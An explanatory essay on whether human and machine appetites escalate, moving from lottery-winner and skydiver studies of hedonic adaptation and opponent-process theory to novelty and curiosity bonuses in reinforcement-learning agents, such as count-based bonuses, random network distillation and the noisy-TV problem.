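A pay rise that delights someone in January may feel ordinary by June. Psychologists call this *hedonic adaptation*, the tendency of people's feelings to drift back towards their usual level after a change for better or worse. People often cite it as proof that human wants grow without end, reasoning that someone who gets used to everything will always need more.

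The argument has four steps: pleasures weaken with repetition, people come to judge what they have against a higher standard, they look for something stronger or newer in order to feel as good as before, and nothing ever stops them looking. The experiments on meals already support the first step, which is local satiation, but the other three need separate evidence.

### Getting used to a fortune

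The best-known evidence comes from *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed winners of the Illinois state lottery, people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group from the same areas as the winners. Everyone rated their happiness and their enjoyment of everyday things, such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend, on a scale from 0 to 5.

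| Group | People | Happiness now | Enjoyment of everyday things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 22 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Paralysed accident victims | 29 | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and they enjoyed everyday things less. Brickman and his colleagues thought that a huge win makes small pleasures seem poor by comparison, which would mean that the winners' standard had shifted. The accident victims rated their happiness 0.86 points below the comparison group, although popular accounts often claim that they had returned to normal.

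With 22 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real gain. They had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. If the true gain had been 0.2 standard deviations, they would have detected it about one time in ten. They also interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't measure how anyone's happiness had changed since the win.

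A much larger study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020), came to a different answer. The researchers surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared winners of large prizes with matched players. Since chance decides who wins, later differences between the two groups probably come from the money. The researchers also registered their methods in advance, which keeps people from trying several analyses and publishing the most striking one.

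According to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, lottery players rated their happiness from 0 to 10 and said how satisfied they were with life nowadays. They also answered questions about their satisfaction with things such as their health, home and finances, and about problems such as anxiety and poor sleep. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with life, and the gain lasted for more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

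People therefore don't adapt fully to wealth, at least in how they judge their lives. Their everyday feelings may adapt further, which would fit the 1978 result, since Brickman and his colleagues asked about happiness. Some of the gain in satisfaction may also have faded in the first five years after the win, which the Swedish survey didn't cover.

### Why partial adaptation matters

Suppose a person's pleasure is the gap between what they have and what they are used to. Each year, what they are used to moves halfway towards what they have. If they start from nothing and get 8 units, they feel 8 units of pleasure in the first year, 4 in the second, 2 in the third and eventually almost none. To keep feeling 8, they need 4 more units every year.

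Now suppose people only ever get used to three-quarters of what they have. Someone with 32 units would still feel 8 of them permanently. A person who wanted to keep feeling 8 would need more each year for a while, but the increases would shrink and the total would never pass 32. In the early years, this person would look like someone whose wants had no limit.

So the claim of endless escalation holds only if people adapt completely, or almost completely. If people got used to 99% of what they had, the same person would need 800 units, which most people could never reach. Lindqvist and colleagues did not estimate this percentage, but a gain in satisfaction that lasts more than a decade is hard to reconcile with complete adaptation.

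Even complete adaptation would not show that people go on to seek more. A winner who has got used to a big house might stay in it. Neither lottery study measured how much more money the winners wanted, but the Swedish one provides indirect evidence. Lindqvist and colleagues found that greater satisfaction with their finances was an important reason the winners were more satisfied with life. If the winners' financial wants had grown as fast as their wealth, they would probably have been as dissatisfied with their finances as before they won.

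### How a terrifying jump becomes a pleasure

The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed a mechanism that could make people more eager to repeat an experience the more often they have it. In *opponent-process theory*, the brain resists any strong feeling by producing an opposite one. *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) calls the direct response to an event the *a* process and the opposing response the *b* process. A person's feeling at any moment is the difference between the two.

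The *a* process starts quickly, lasts as long as the event does and stays about as strong however often the event happens. The *b* process starts late and builds and fades slowly, so it continues for a while after the event ends. With repetition, it starts sooner, grows larger and lasts longer. Going without the event weakens it again.

Parachuting shows what this means in practice. Solomon (1980), in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, summarises the psychologist Seymour Epstein's observations of military parachutists:

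| | First few jumps | After many jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | Anxiety | Eagerness |
| In free fall | Terror | Thrill |
| After landing | A few stunned minutes, then relief for about 10 minutes | Exhilaration, often for 2 to 3 hours |

Suppose free fall produces 10 units of fear every time. On the first jump, the opposing process reaches only 3 units, so the jumper's fear falls from 10 units to 7. On landing, the fear stops but the opposing process lingers, leaving 3 units of relief. By the hundredth jump, the opposing process reaches 9 units almost at once, so the jumper feels about 1 unit of fear in the air and 9 units of pleasure on the ground.

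Subtracting the opposing process from the fear can't easily explain the thrill that veteran skydivers feel during the fall. The fall would become pleasant only if the opposing process grew larger than the fear while the danger was still present. Solomon and Corbit acknowledge that their model cannot yet deal precisely with such changes in the quality of a feeling.

The theory has firmer support from experiments on dogs. At first, shocks to the hind feet raised the dogs' heart rates, in some cases by as much as 150 beats a minute, and the rates dipped below normal when the shocks stopped. After several sessions, the shocks barely raised the heart rate, but the dip afterwards was much deeper and lasted up to five minutes, up from a minute at most. The theory predicts this pattern, although heart rate is only an indirect measure of how a dog feels.

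### A stronger wish for the same thing

Opponent-process theory predicts a stronger wish to repeat an experience, which is different from wanting a more intense or newer one. A veteran parachutist gets more pleasure from an ordinary jump than a beginner does, and so has less reason to look for a more extreme one.

The reverse happens when the experience starts out pleasant. Solomon describes how the first few doses of an opiate bring intense pleasure, then mild discomfort. After many doses, the pleasure has mostly gone and withdrawal is severe, so the user takes the drug mainly to relieve it. Larger doses would make sense here, because the user has become tolerant to the old ones.

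How long the opposing feeling lasts also matters. Solomon and Corbit describe a laboratory dog that gets one chocolate sweet, then stares tensely at the experimenter's hand for 15 to 30 seconds before losing interest. They compare this to people eating peanuts, who find it hard to stop unless they are interrupted for longer than the craving lasts. Someone may eat a whole bowl and have no stronger desire for peanuts the next day than they did before.

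The theory can describe a novelty drive only if new experiences in general share one opposing process. Someone who travelled constantly would then enjoy each new city less and feel worse at home. If each city had its own opposing process, every new city would bring the full pleasure. Solomon and Corbit's examples are all repeated encounters with the same thing, such as a drug or a shock, so they don't show whether different new experiences share a process.

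### What experienced skydivers feel

Price and Bundesen (2005), in *Emotional change in skydivers in relation to experience*, compared 29 novices, 42 skydivers with moderate experience and 34 with a lot. The novices' emotions changed much more from before the jump to after it than those of the most experienced group. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the main emotions were anxiety before the jump and happiness after it, and the most experienced skydivers had each made more than 500 jumps.

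Price and Bundesen concluded that experience had reduced skydivers' anxiety and increased their fun and happiness. The smaller swing among experienced skydivers therefore comes largely from how they felt before the jump, not from enjoying it less. More experienced skydivers also scored higher on a measure of "addiction" to the sport.

The three groups contained different people, and skydivers with hundreds of jumps are a very unusual minority. *The Effect of Conflict-Producing Stress on Sensory, Perceptual and Cognitive Functioning* (Fenz, 1963) cites figures from a large parachuting centre where fewer than 15% of 2,800 first-time jumpers made a second jump. One beginner told Fenz that the jump was among the most exciting experiences of his life, but that he would "never, never ever want to go through it again".

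If calm people are more likely to return for another jump, experienced skydivers will be calmer as a group than beginners even if nobody adapts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 beginners are calm from the start and all of them continue, while 50 of the 900 frightened ones do. Two-thirds of the continuing jumpers would then be calm, compared with a tenth of the beginners.

Two further findings suggest that repetition is only part of the explanation. Human Kinetics' *Anxiety patterns and performance* describes how researchers told an experienced jumper that his parachute could fail on any of his next ten jumps. His arousal then rose until the jump, as a novice's does. It also reports that novices who learned to control anxiety before their first jump showed the experienced pattern straight away. Jumpers' beliefs about the danger and their ways of handling fear can therefore produce changes that look like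 the slow growth of an opposing process.

The body may adapt less than feelings do. *State anxiety and cortisol reactivity to skydiving* compared 11 first-time jumpers with 13 experienced ones, who had made 398 jumps on average. The first-timers were more anxious, but the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in both groups. With only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

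### Does thrill-seeking dull everyday life?

If thrills raise the standard by which people judge everything else, skydivers might find ordinary life flat, just as the lottery winners in the 1978 study enjoyed breakfast less. That would give skydivers a reason to jump more and more. Franken, Zijlstra and Muris (2006), in *Are nonpharmacological induced rewards related to anhedonia?*, tested this by giving skydivers and rowers questionnaires on *anhedonia*, the loss of pleasure in ordinary activities. The skydivers reported more anhedonia than the rowers.

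The researchers took this as evidence that skydiving resembles addiction. But they compared two groups at one time, so they could not tell whether jumping had dulled the skydivers' pleasure or whether people who already found life dull had taken up jumping. If one person in ten found everyday life dull, and such people were three times as likely as others to become skydivers, a quarter of skydivers would find life dull even if jumping had no effect.

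The choice of rowers may also matter, because they train regularly, often in a team, and may enjoy everyday life more than most people. A third group that did neither sport would help show whether the skydivers enjoyed everyday life less than usual or the rowers enjoyed it more.

The result does not follow directly from opponent-process theory either. In Solomon's account, experienced parachutists feel exhilarated for hours after landing and then return to their resting state. He states that feelings do not reverse again once this after-effect has faded, so the theory gives no reason to expect a low mood days later.

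Later writers have sometimes overstated the finding. *Development and Initial Validation of a Rock Climbing Craving Questionnaire (RCCQ)* (2018) describes it as anhedonia that skydivers experienced during periods without jumping, but Franken and colleagues' own summary describes only a difference between skydivers and rowers.

Research on drug use gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. The student thesis *The roles of the sensation-seeking personality trait and decision-making on anhedonia* cites a 2014 review of studies that followed people over time, in which loss of pleasure seemed to result from drug use rather than cause it. But drugs act directly on the brain's reward system, so the result may not apply to sport.

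*An exploratory randomized controlled trial of personalized lifestyle advice* assigned tandem skydives in an experiment with 69 young adults who had lasting anhedonia and were willing to jump. The researchers wanted to know whether the jump would motivate participants to follow lifestyle advice. The University of Groningen's *Pleasure returns after lifestyle advice* (2016) reports that the advice increased participants' ability to feel pleasure, but the jump had no positive effect. Because the experiment tested only a single jump, it can't show what effect hundreds would have.

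To test for escalation, researchers would have to follow people from their first jump, including those who quit, and offer them the same choice of jumps at the same price each year. If exposure increases demand, the same people should choose more jumps, or more extreme ones, over time. None of the skydiving studies above did this, so the claim that skydivers need ever more rests on comparisons between different people and on self-reports.

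### Stronger or newer

Price and Bundesen predicted that experienced skydivers would seek something like their original experience by adding mid-air manoeuvres, night jumps and more free fall. This prediction combines *escalation in intensity*, which means wanting a stronger version of the same experience, with *escalation in variety*, which means wanting more kinds of experience.

People who want ever more intensity soon reach physical limits. If a skydiver needed each year's jumps to be 10% more intense than the last year's, the jumps would have to be 6.7 times as intense after 20 years and 117 times as intense after 50. But someone falling belly-down stops gaining speed after about 12 seconds, at roughly 190 kilometres an hour. Jumping from higher up makes the fall longer but, at ordinary heights, hardly any faster.

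Variety is much easier to supply. If a jumper can choose day or night, alone or in a group, one of 10 landing sites and one of 20 manoeuvres, there are 800 kinds of jump. Trying them all at one a month would take more than 66 years. As with sausages and chicken, though, tiring of one jump might make similar ones less appealing. A jumper who no longer cared where they landed would have only 80 kinds left, enough for less than seven years.

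A skydiver who wants to try one new kind of jump a month wants 12 a year, whether in the first year or the fiftieth. The total they have tried keeps growing, but trying more does not make them want more each year. So a taste for novelty can last for life without escalating, and much of what people call escalation may be a steady appetite that has moved on to something else.

Exposure can also increase demand for variety. A beginner skydiver may notice only that they are falling, while an expert can tell 20 manoeuvres apart and want to master each one. Demand grows with experience, as it does for Marshall's music lover, but here it grows because the skydiver has learned to distinguish more states.

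### What stops people

Fenz's figures suggest that most people who try parachuting stop because they don't want to do it again, though cost and distance may explain some of the drop-out. Escalation seems uncommon among those who continue. *Why do we climb mountains?* found that most people who climbed regularly or in extreme conditions showed no behavioural addiction, although a vulnerable subgroup did.

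Craving alone is not evidence that demand grows. The review *What factors explain extreme sport participation?* reports that participants commonly wanted to repeat the experience, but that it was hard to tell addiction from a deep passion for the sport. Someone can badly miss climbing and still be content with the same number of climbs every year.

Money, time, injury and family also limit how much people do, and exploration tends to decline with age, so doing less does not show that a person has had enough. No one has found a feeling of fullness for thrills that builds up as it does during a meal, although fatigue can end a day's skydiving.

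Some enthusiasts put their sport ahead of most other things. Buckley (2015), in *Adventure Thrills are Addictive*, describes surfers who skip work when the waves are good, even if it risks their jobs. He also reports that some businesses near popular windsurfing spots have contracts that let staff leave when the wind passes a set speed. Even these employees can sail only when there is enough wind.

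## Machines paid for reaching rare states

Researchers have to use questionnaires and drop-out rates to infer how much a skydiver wants to jump again. An engineer defines an artificial agent's drive for novelty with a formula, so anyone can calculate how much reward the agent can earn from novelty over 10,000 steps or ten million.

The simplest formula is a *count-based bonus*. The agent counts its visits to each state, and the nth visit to a state earns an intrinsic reward of 1/√n. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Because the count never goes down, the reward for a state never recovers, whereas a reward based on the state's share of all visits can rise again while the agent visits other states.

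### How the bonus moves an agent on

Suppose an agent with no task can move freely between three rooms. After it visits one room once, going back would give a reward of 0.71 and entering an unseen room would give 1, so it moves on. Once it has seen all three, it does best to go to the room it has visited least, so it keeps circulating and the visit counts never differ by more than one.

Adding a task reward changes this. Suppose there are only two rooms, A and B, and A also gives a task reward of 0.5 on every visit. An agent that always takes the larger immediate reward enters B for the second time after 23 visits to A, and for the third time after 167. It never enters B a fourth time, because that visit would earn exactly 0.5 and A always gives slightly more. The task reward outweighs the agent's curiosity, as the price of tea outweighed the desire for more tea in Marshall's example.

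### Ten thousand steps

The table shows what an agent earns in 10,000 steps from the 1/√n bonus and from two bonuses that shrink faster.

| Reward for the nth visit | One state, 10,000 visits | 100 states, 100 visits each | 10,000 states, one visit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 198.5 | 1,859 | 10,000 |
| 1/n | 9.8 | 519 | 10,000 |
| 1/n² | 1.6 | 163 | 10,000 |

With the 1/√n bonus, spreading the steps over 100 states instead of one multiplies the total bonus by more than nine. A state visited n times earns a total of about 2√n, so the agent's reward from each state grows with the square root of its visits, just as the shopper's value for each good grew with the square root of its quantity.

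In a world with M states, an agent that spreads T steps evenly across them receives a total reward of about 2√(MT), or 2√(M/T) per step. With 100 states, the average reward per step is 0.19 after 10,000 steps and 0.02 after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. If every step leads to a new state, the average stays at 1.

The total can grow without limit even as the average falls. A million visits to a single state earn 1,998.5, and a hundred million earn about ten times that. Lifetime novelty under this bonus therefore has no ceiling of the form c × M, even when M is 1, because no finite c covers all the visits to a state. With the 1/n² bonus, visits to one state can never earn more than 1.645 (π²/6) in total, so 100 states can never yield more than 164.5.

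The total reward from a 1/n bonus, which *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists among the popular choices, is also unbounded, but it grows very slowly. An agent must visit a single state about 12,000 times to collect a total of 10, and more than 270 million times to collect 20.

### Why the bounded bonus can give up too soon

The bonus uses a square root because an agent's statistical uncertainty about a state shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits, as Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. They trace the bonus to a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman, which has a guaranteed limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best behaviour.

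Suppose two options differ by 0.01 on average, and the reward from each varies by about 1 between tries. The average of n tries is typically off by about 1/√n, so it takes about 10,000 tries of each option to tell them apart. The 1/√n bonus stays at or above 0.01 for 10,000 tries, the 1/n bonus for 100 and the 1/n² bonus for 10. An agent whose total bonus is bounded, as it is with 1/n², may therefore settle on the wrong option because the remaining bonus is too small to make it keep testing the other.

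Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour if its bonus is at most a constant divided by the number of visits, n. This rules out bonuses of 1/n and 1/n².

Some algorithms make the agent even more persistent. The *upper-confidence bound* algorithm, which *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) uses as its starting point, adds a bonus for rarely tried options, usually √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of steps so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried the option. The bonus for an option slowly rises while the agent ignores it. In the example with two rooms, the agent would enter the empty room roughly 60 times in 10,000 steps and 110 times in a million. It never stops checking the empty room, but the share of steps it spends there falls from 0.6% to about 0.01%.

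### A drive that finishes

Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published a different rule in their 2002 algorithm R-MAX, which *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) groups with the count-based methods. R-MAX treats each combination of a state and an action as unknown until the agent has tried it m times. Until then, the agent plans as if the combination gave the highest possible reward. After that, the agent relies on what it has observed.

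With m = 10, 100 states and 4 actions, this optimism can reward at most 100 × 4 × 10 = 4,000 visits. An agent that takes one step a second could make them in just over an hour, and afterwards no state would attract it for its novelty. By the definition used so far, this drive is satiable, and the satisfaction is permanent.

The number of rewarded visits the agent needs depends on m. Ten tries are too few to notice small differences between options. If the engineer raises m to 10,000 to tell apart rewards that differ by 0.01, the agent may need 4 million rewarded visits. The agent never rechecks a combination it has marked as known, so it could miss a later change in the world.

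R-MAX finishes exploring only if the number of states is finite. In a world with 4 actions where new states keep appearing, each new state requires up to 40 more visits.

### What counts as the same state

Bellemare and colleagues explain why simply counting visits to each state fails in large worlds such as video games. An agent that sees the screen as pixels almost never sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly all screens have a count of zero and seem equally new.

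Their solution was the *pseudo-count*, which estimates how many times an agent has in effect visited a state, based on how much a *density model* learns from seeing it. The model gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. If p is a screen's probability before the agent sees it again and p′ is its probability afterwards, the pseudo-count is p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p). For example, if an agent has seen a screen twice in 100 steps and sees it again, the screen's frequency rises from 2/100 to 3/101. With these values as p and p′, the formula gives exactly 2.

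A model that generalises also lowers the bonus for new states that resemble familiar ones. Suppose a new screen looks like familiar ones, and seeing it once raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.06. Its pseudo-count is 4.7, so the bonus is about 0.46, as if the agent had already been there nearly five times.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level and very few rewards. Most published agents scored close to zero. An agent with the pseudo-count bonus learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames. This ten-year-old result showed that a machine's novelty bonus could fade for kinds of screen instead of exact screens.

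How fast the model learns also affects how much the agent tires. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory needs the model's rate of learning to fall over time. If the model instead always moves 0.1% of the way towards the latest screen, it forgets old visits as fast as it records new ones. A screen that takes up a tenth of the agent's time then has a pseudo-count of about 100 however long the agent runs. The bonus for that screen never drops below about 0.1, so even in a tiny world the agent would go on earning novelty rewards at a steady rate.

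Other methods compare the current state directly with stored ones. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) scores the current state's similarity to each of its nearest neighbours in memory and uses the sum as a count. With similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to three earlier states, the count would be 1.5 and the bonus about 0.82.

The choice of what to compare matters more than the formula. Badia and colleagues built Random Disco Maze, in which every piece of wall took one of five colours at random at each step. With 100 pieces of wall, there would be about 10⁷⁰ colour patterns. Agents that compared states of the maze through an untrained network learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode. They then moved back and forth between two positions, since the changing colours made every step look new.

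To fix this, Badia and colleagues trained a network to work out from two consecutive screens which action the agent had taken. The colours don't help with that, so the network learned to ignore them. An agent that used the network's description of each screen explored each branch of the maze as far as it could before turning back. But the network can also overlook anything that takes more than one step to respond to an action.

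### A limited number of directions

Similarity can limit an agent's total reward even when there are infinitely many states. Suppose an agent describes each state with d numbers, such as its brightness and loudness, scaled so that the vector φ of these numbers has length at most 1. The agent keeps a matrix Λ, which starts as the identity matrix, and adds φφᵀ to it after each visit. The squared bonus for a new state is φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, which is large only if φ points in a direction that earlier visits have not covered. If every state has its own number that is 1 in that state and 0 in all others, the bonus is exactly the 1/√n bonus.

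*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) states the elliptical potential lemma. If each squared bonus is capped at 1, the squared bonuses add up to at most 2d ln(1 + T/d) over T steps. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, this limit is about 230, and doubling the number of steps raises it by only about 14.

*Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024) gives the intuition that a space with d dimensions has only finitely many "different directions". An agent that knows bright quiet places and dark loud ones has little left to learn from a place that mixes the two. The number of independent ways in which states can differ therefore limits the total novelty reward, however many states there are.

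The limit of 230 applies to the sum of the squared bonuses, and the bonuses themselves can add up to more. By a standard inequality, they add up to at most about 15,000 over a million steps, an average of at most 0.015 per step. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the same argument for agents that run indefinitely, and its limit on the sum also grows roughly as the square root of time. As with the tally, the total can keep growing indefinitely, but the average bonus per step goes to zero.

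The figure of 230 also limits how often anything can seem very new. In a million steps, the agent can get the full bonus of 1 at most 230 times, and a bonus of 0.5 or more at most 920 times. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) uses the lemma this way to cap the number of episodes in which the agent is highly uncertain.

### Noticing more

An agent that learns to tell more states apart has more to be curious about. If the agent that visited 100 states 100 times each goes on as before, its next 10,000 steps earn about 827. If it instead gains a sensor that reveals 100 versions of each state, the world is unchanged, but the agent starts a new count for each version. If it can reach a new version at every step, the next 10,000 steps earn 10,000.

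The same happens with linear features. Over a million steps, the sum of squared bonuses is at most about 230 with 10 features, 1,840 with 100 and 13,800 with 1,000.

Many agents learn their features as they explore, so what counts as new to them changes during training, as it does for a skydiver with experience. The extra curiosity is useful if the new distinctions matter to something the agent will have to do, but the colours in Random Disco Maze never mattered to the agent's task.

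### Rewarding wrong predictions

An agent with a *prediction-error bonus* learns to predict what will happen next instead of counting, and its reward is the size of its prediction error. Familiar places become predictable, so their rewards shrink. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 54 games and simulations with no other reward. In Atari games, agents with one version of the bonus outscored a randomly acting agent 75% of the time.

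The agents often played well as a side effect of avoiding the familiar. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing the last life brings back the intact wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it learned to stay alive. When both players in *Pong* were curious agents, their rallies became so long that the game emulator malfunctioned and cycled randomly through background colours.

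This kind of bonus fails when outcomes are random, as it did for the simulated surprise seekers among the 50 random pictures. Suppose an agent flips a coin and earns the square of its prediction error. Its best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so every flip earns 0.25 and 10,000 flips earn 2,500.

Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment about a television that shows random static. Burda and colleagues built a version of it in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward in the room furthest from the start. Without curiosity, the agent never found the reward. With a prediction-error bonus, it usually learned to reach the reward every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, the agents learned much more slowly, although some eventually reached the reward consistently with enough training.

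*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a more recent experiment on what such an agent fails to learn. It used a grid of 900 cells. In 450 of them, the 200-pixel picture never changed, while noisy cells showed random pixels on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average error in predicting the unchanging cells was 2.3 for an agent that moved at random and 7.1 for one that sought prediction errors. The unavoidable error in the noisy cells is also about 7.1, so the error-seeking agent had apparently learned almost nothing about the cells it could have learned to predict.

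In principle, the agent could instead seek places where its predictions are improving, but the engineer then has to prevent noise from looking like improvement. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards on prediction tasks, some of which were unlearnable. Rewards for the amount of learning worked well if each predictor lowered its learning rate when it was making no progress. A predictor with a fixed learning rate keeps responding to noise, so it always seems to be learning.

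### Predicting a random network

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tried to keep prediction error as the bonus without asking the machine to predict anything random. Their method, RND, uses a neural network with random settings that never change. A second network learns to predict the first one's output for each screen, and its error is the bonus. The same screen always produces the same output, so there is nothing random to predict.

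An agent rewarded only with this bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and 21 in one run. The agent scored highest when it interacted with certain objects, but its score later fell because it had no reason to repeat those interactions once they became familiar. When the researchers added the game's own rewards, their best agent often found 22 rooms.

Whether an RND agent tires of a random television depends on how many different pictures the television can show. Suppose it shows 50 pictures in random order. An agent that tries to predict the next picture will keep making errors, but an RND agent will get used to all 50 and lose interest. If the television instead shows static with 200 black or white pixels, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible pictures. The RND agent will never see most of them, so it will tire of the static only if its predictor learns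 to treat all static as alike.

*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a maze where the agent carried a television it could watch at any time. RND's highest rewards still came mainly from the television. Counting visits can avoid the problem in small grid worlds, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports, but it becomes impractical when there are very many states. Counting observations can also favour variety that teaches the agent nothing, like that of the display in Viteri and colleagues' alarm example.

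### A memory that empties

Badia and colleagues saw that once these bonuses fade, an agent has no reason to return to a familiar state, even one that leads to places worth exploring. Their agent, Never Give Up, therefore measured novelty within a single *episode*, such as one play of a game. Its memory of visited states started empty each time, so a state it had visited thousands of times in earlier episodes could earn the agent as large a bonus as a completely new one.

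With 100 states again, consider a simplified bonus that pays 1/√n for the nth visit to a state in an episode. If an episode lasts 100 steps, the agent can visit every state once and earn 100, then do the same in the next episode. Over 10,000 steps, it earns 10,000, compared with 1,859 if the visit counts never reset. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the total over the same 10,000 steps is about 5,020, and the average reward per step stays at about 0.5 however many episodes the agent plays.

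Badia and colleagues also multiplied the bonus by a factor based on RND, which was higher for states that were new to the agent over its whole life. They kept this factor between 1 and 5, so long experience could remove the extra reward but could not push the bonus below its within-episode value. The agent therefore tires of each state during an episode, but not permanently.

The researchers wrote that this drive "cannot be easily turned off", so they trained one network to follow 32 policies that gave the bonus different weights, from 0 to 0.3. They measured the agent's scores using the policy with a weight of 0. The table compares this design with the same underlying agent without a novelty bonus, and with a version that had only one policy and was always curious. Each score is an average of three runs.

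| Game | No novelty bonus | One policy, always curious | 32 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pitfall!* | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
| *Private Eye* | 32,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| *Pong* | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| *Breakout* | 838 | 864 | 533 |

Endless curiosity helped greatly in *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, where rewards are hard to find. In *Pong*, where the agent scores often, the always-curious version lost badly, while the version that could set curiosity aside nearly matched the agent with no bonus. Separate policies did not remove all the harm to scores in *Breakout*. Badia and colleagues thought that learning to explore still interfered slightly with learning to play because the policies shared a network.

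An R-MAX agent stops exploring because nothing is left to explore, whereas a Never Give Up agent stops only when its operators choose a policy without curiosity. Metoyer has since compared episodic novelty with a need that returns after being satisfied.

### What current work uses

Researchers still use both lifelong and episodic bonuses. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies two episodic ones, E3B and NovelD. E3B applies the formula for linear features described above, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, to learned features of the states in the current episode. Because the calculation restarts each episode, the reward can continue forever, as in Never Give Up. NovelD gives a reward only for the first visit to a state in an episode, and only if the state's RND novelty score is higher than the previous state's. As the agent becomes familiar with the whole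 world, all the RND scores should fall towards zero, so this reward should fade too.

According to the paper, both bonuses may change which policy is best. A bonus avoids this if it works like height on a hill, where the agent loses on the way down whatever it gained on the way up, so a round trip earns nothing. But under an episodic bonus, a tour of 100 rooms earns a reward every time, so an agent may prefer touring to its task.

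Researchers have also begun using counts to train language models. A model learning to solve mathematical problems may get a reward only for a correct final answer, and a bonus for unfamiliar reasoning encourages it to try other approaches. *Count Counts* (2025) argues that the bonus for a whole chain of reasoning should grow with the square root of its length. If each of 100 steps has an uncertainty of 1, the bonus should be 10, not 100. The method also filters the bonus and scales it down so that the model doesn't explore aimlessly or neglect correct answers.

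Robotics researchers still use prediction error. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a robot's curiosity comes from the errors of its vision model and its model of the world. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) builds on RND by replacing its single random network with many, and finds that this matters for reliable exploration across different environments.

The noisy television remains a standard test. *CIG* (2026) includes mazes in which the floor changes to random colours whenever the agent uses the "drop" action. The agent controls when the colours change but can't predict them, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors could earn unlimited reward without exploring the maze.

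Several recent methods reward an agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. Curiosity-Critic compares the model's error with an estimate of the normal error for that situation, so that the agent gets less reward for permanent noise. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), the reward for improvement gradually faded as the agent ran out of things to explore, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a region it had never seen.

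## An agent that seeks only information

Some of the newer methods reward an agent for getting better at prediction. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed an agent whose only goal is to gather as much information as possible about the unknown world it is in.

A *world* here is a complete rule for how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The agent starts with a *prior*, which gives each possible world a probability, and revises these probabilities after every observation using Bayes' rule. Its reward is the *information gain*, a measure of how far the observation moved the probabilities. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) cites a 1995 paper by Storck and colleagues as an earlier example of this reward.

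### A fixed number of bits

One *bit* is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The *entropy* of the agent's beliefs measures its total uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all worlds, where p is a world's probability. With 16 equally likely worlds, each contributes 1/16 × 4, so the entropy is 4 bits. If an observation changes each world's probability from p to q, the information gain is the sum of q × log₂(q/p).

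On average, the gain from an observation equals the fall in entropy. The gain is the sum of q × log₂(1/p) minus the sum of q × log₂(1/q), and the second sum is the entropy after the observation. The agent doesn't know what it will observe, so q could take several values for each world, but their average is always p, because an agent that expected to believe something more strongly tomorrow should already believe it more strongly today. The sum of q × log₂(1/p) therefore averages to the sum of p × log₂(1/p), which is the entropy before the observation.

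When information gains are summed over a series of observations, the intermediate entropies cancel, because the entropy after each observation is the entropy before the next. The expected total gain is the prior's entropy minus the entropy the agent expects to have left at the end. Since entropy can't be negative, the expected total can't exceed the prior's entropy, however long the agent explores. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) proves that expected gains add up in this way.

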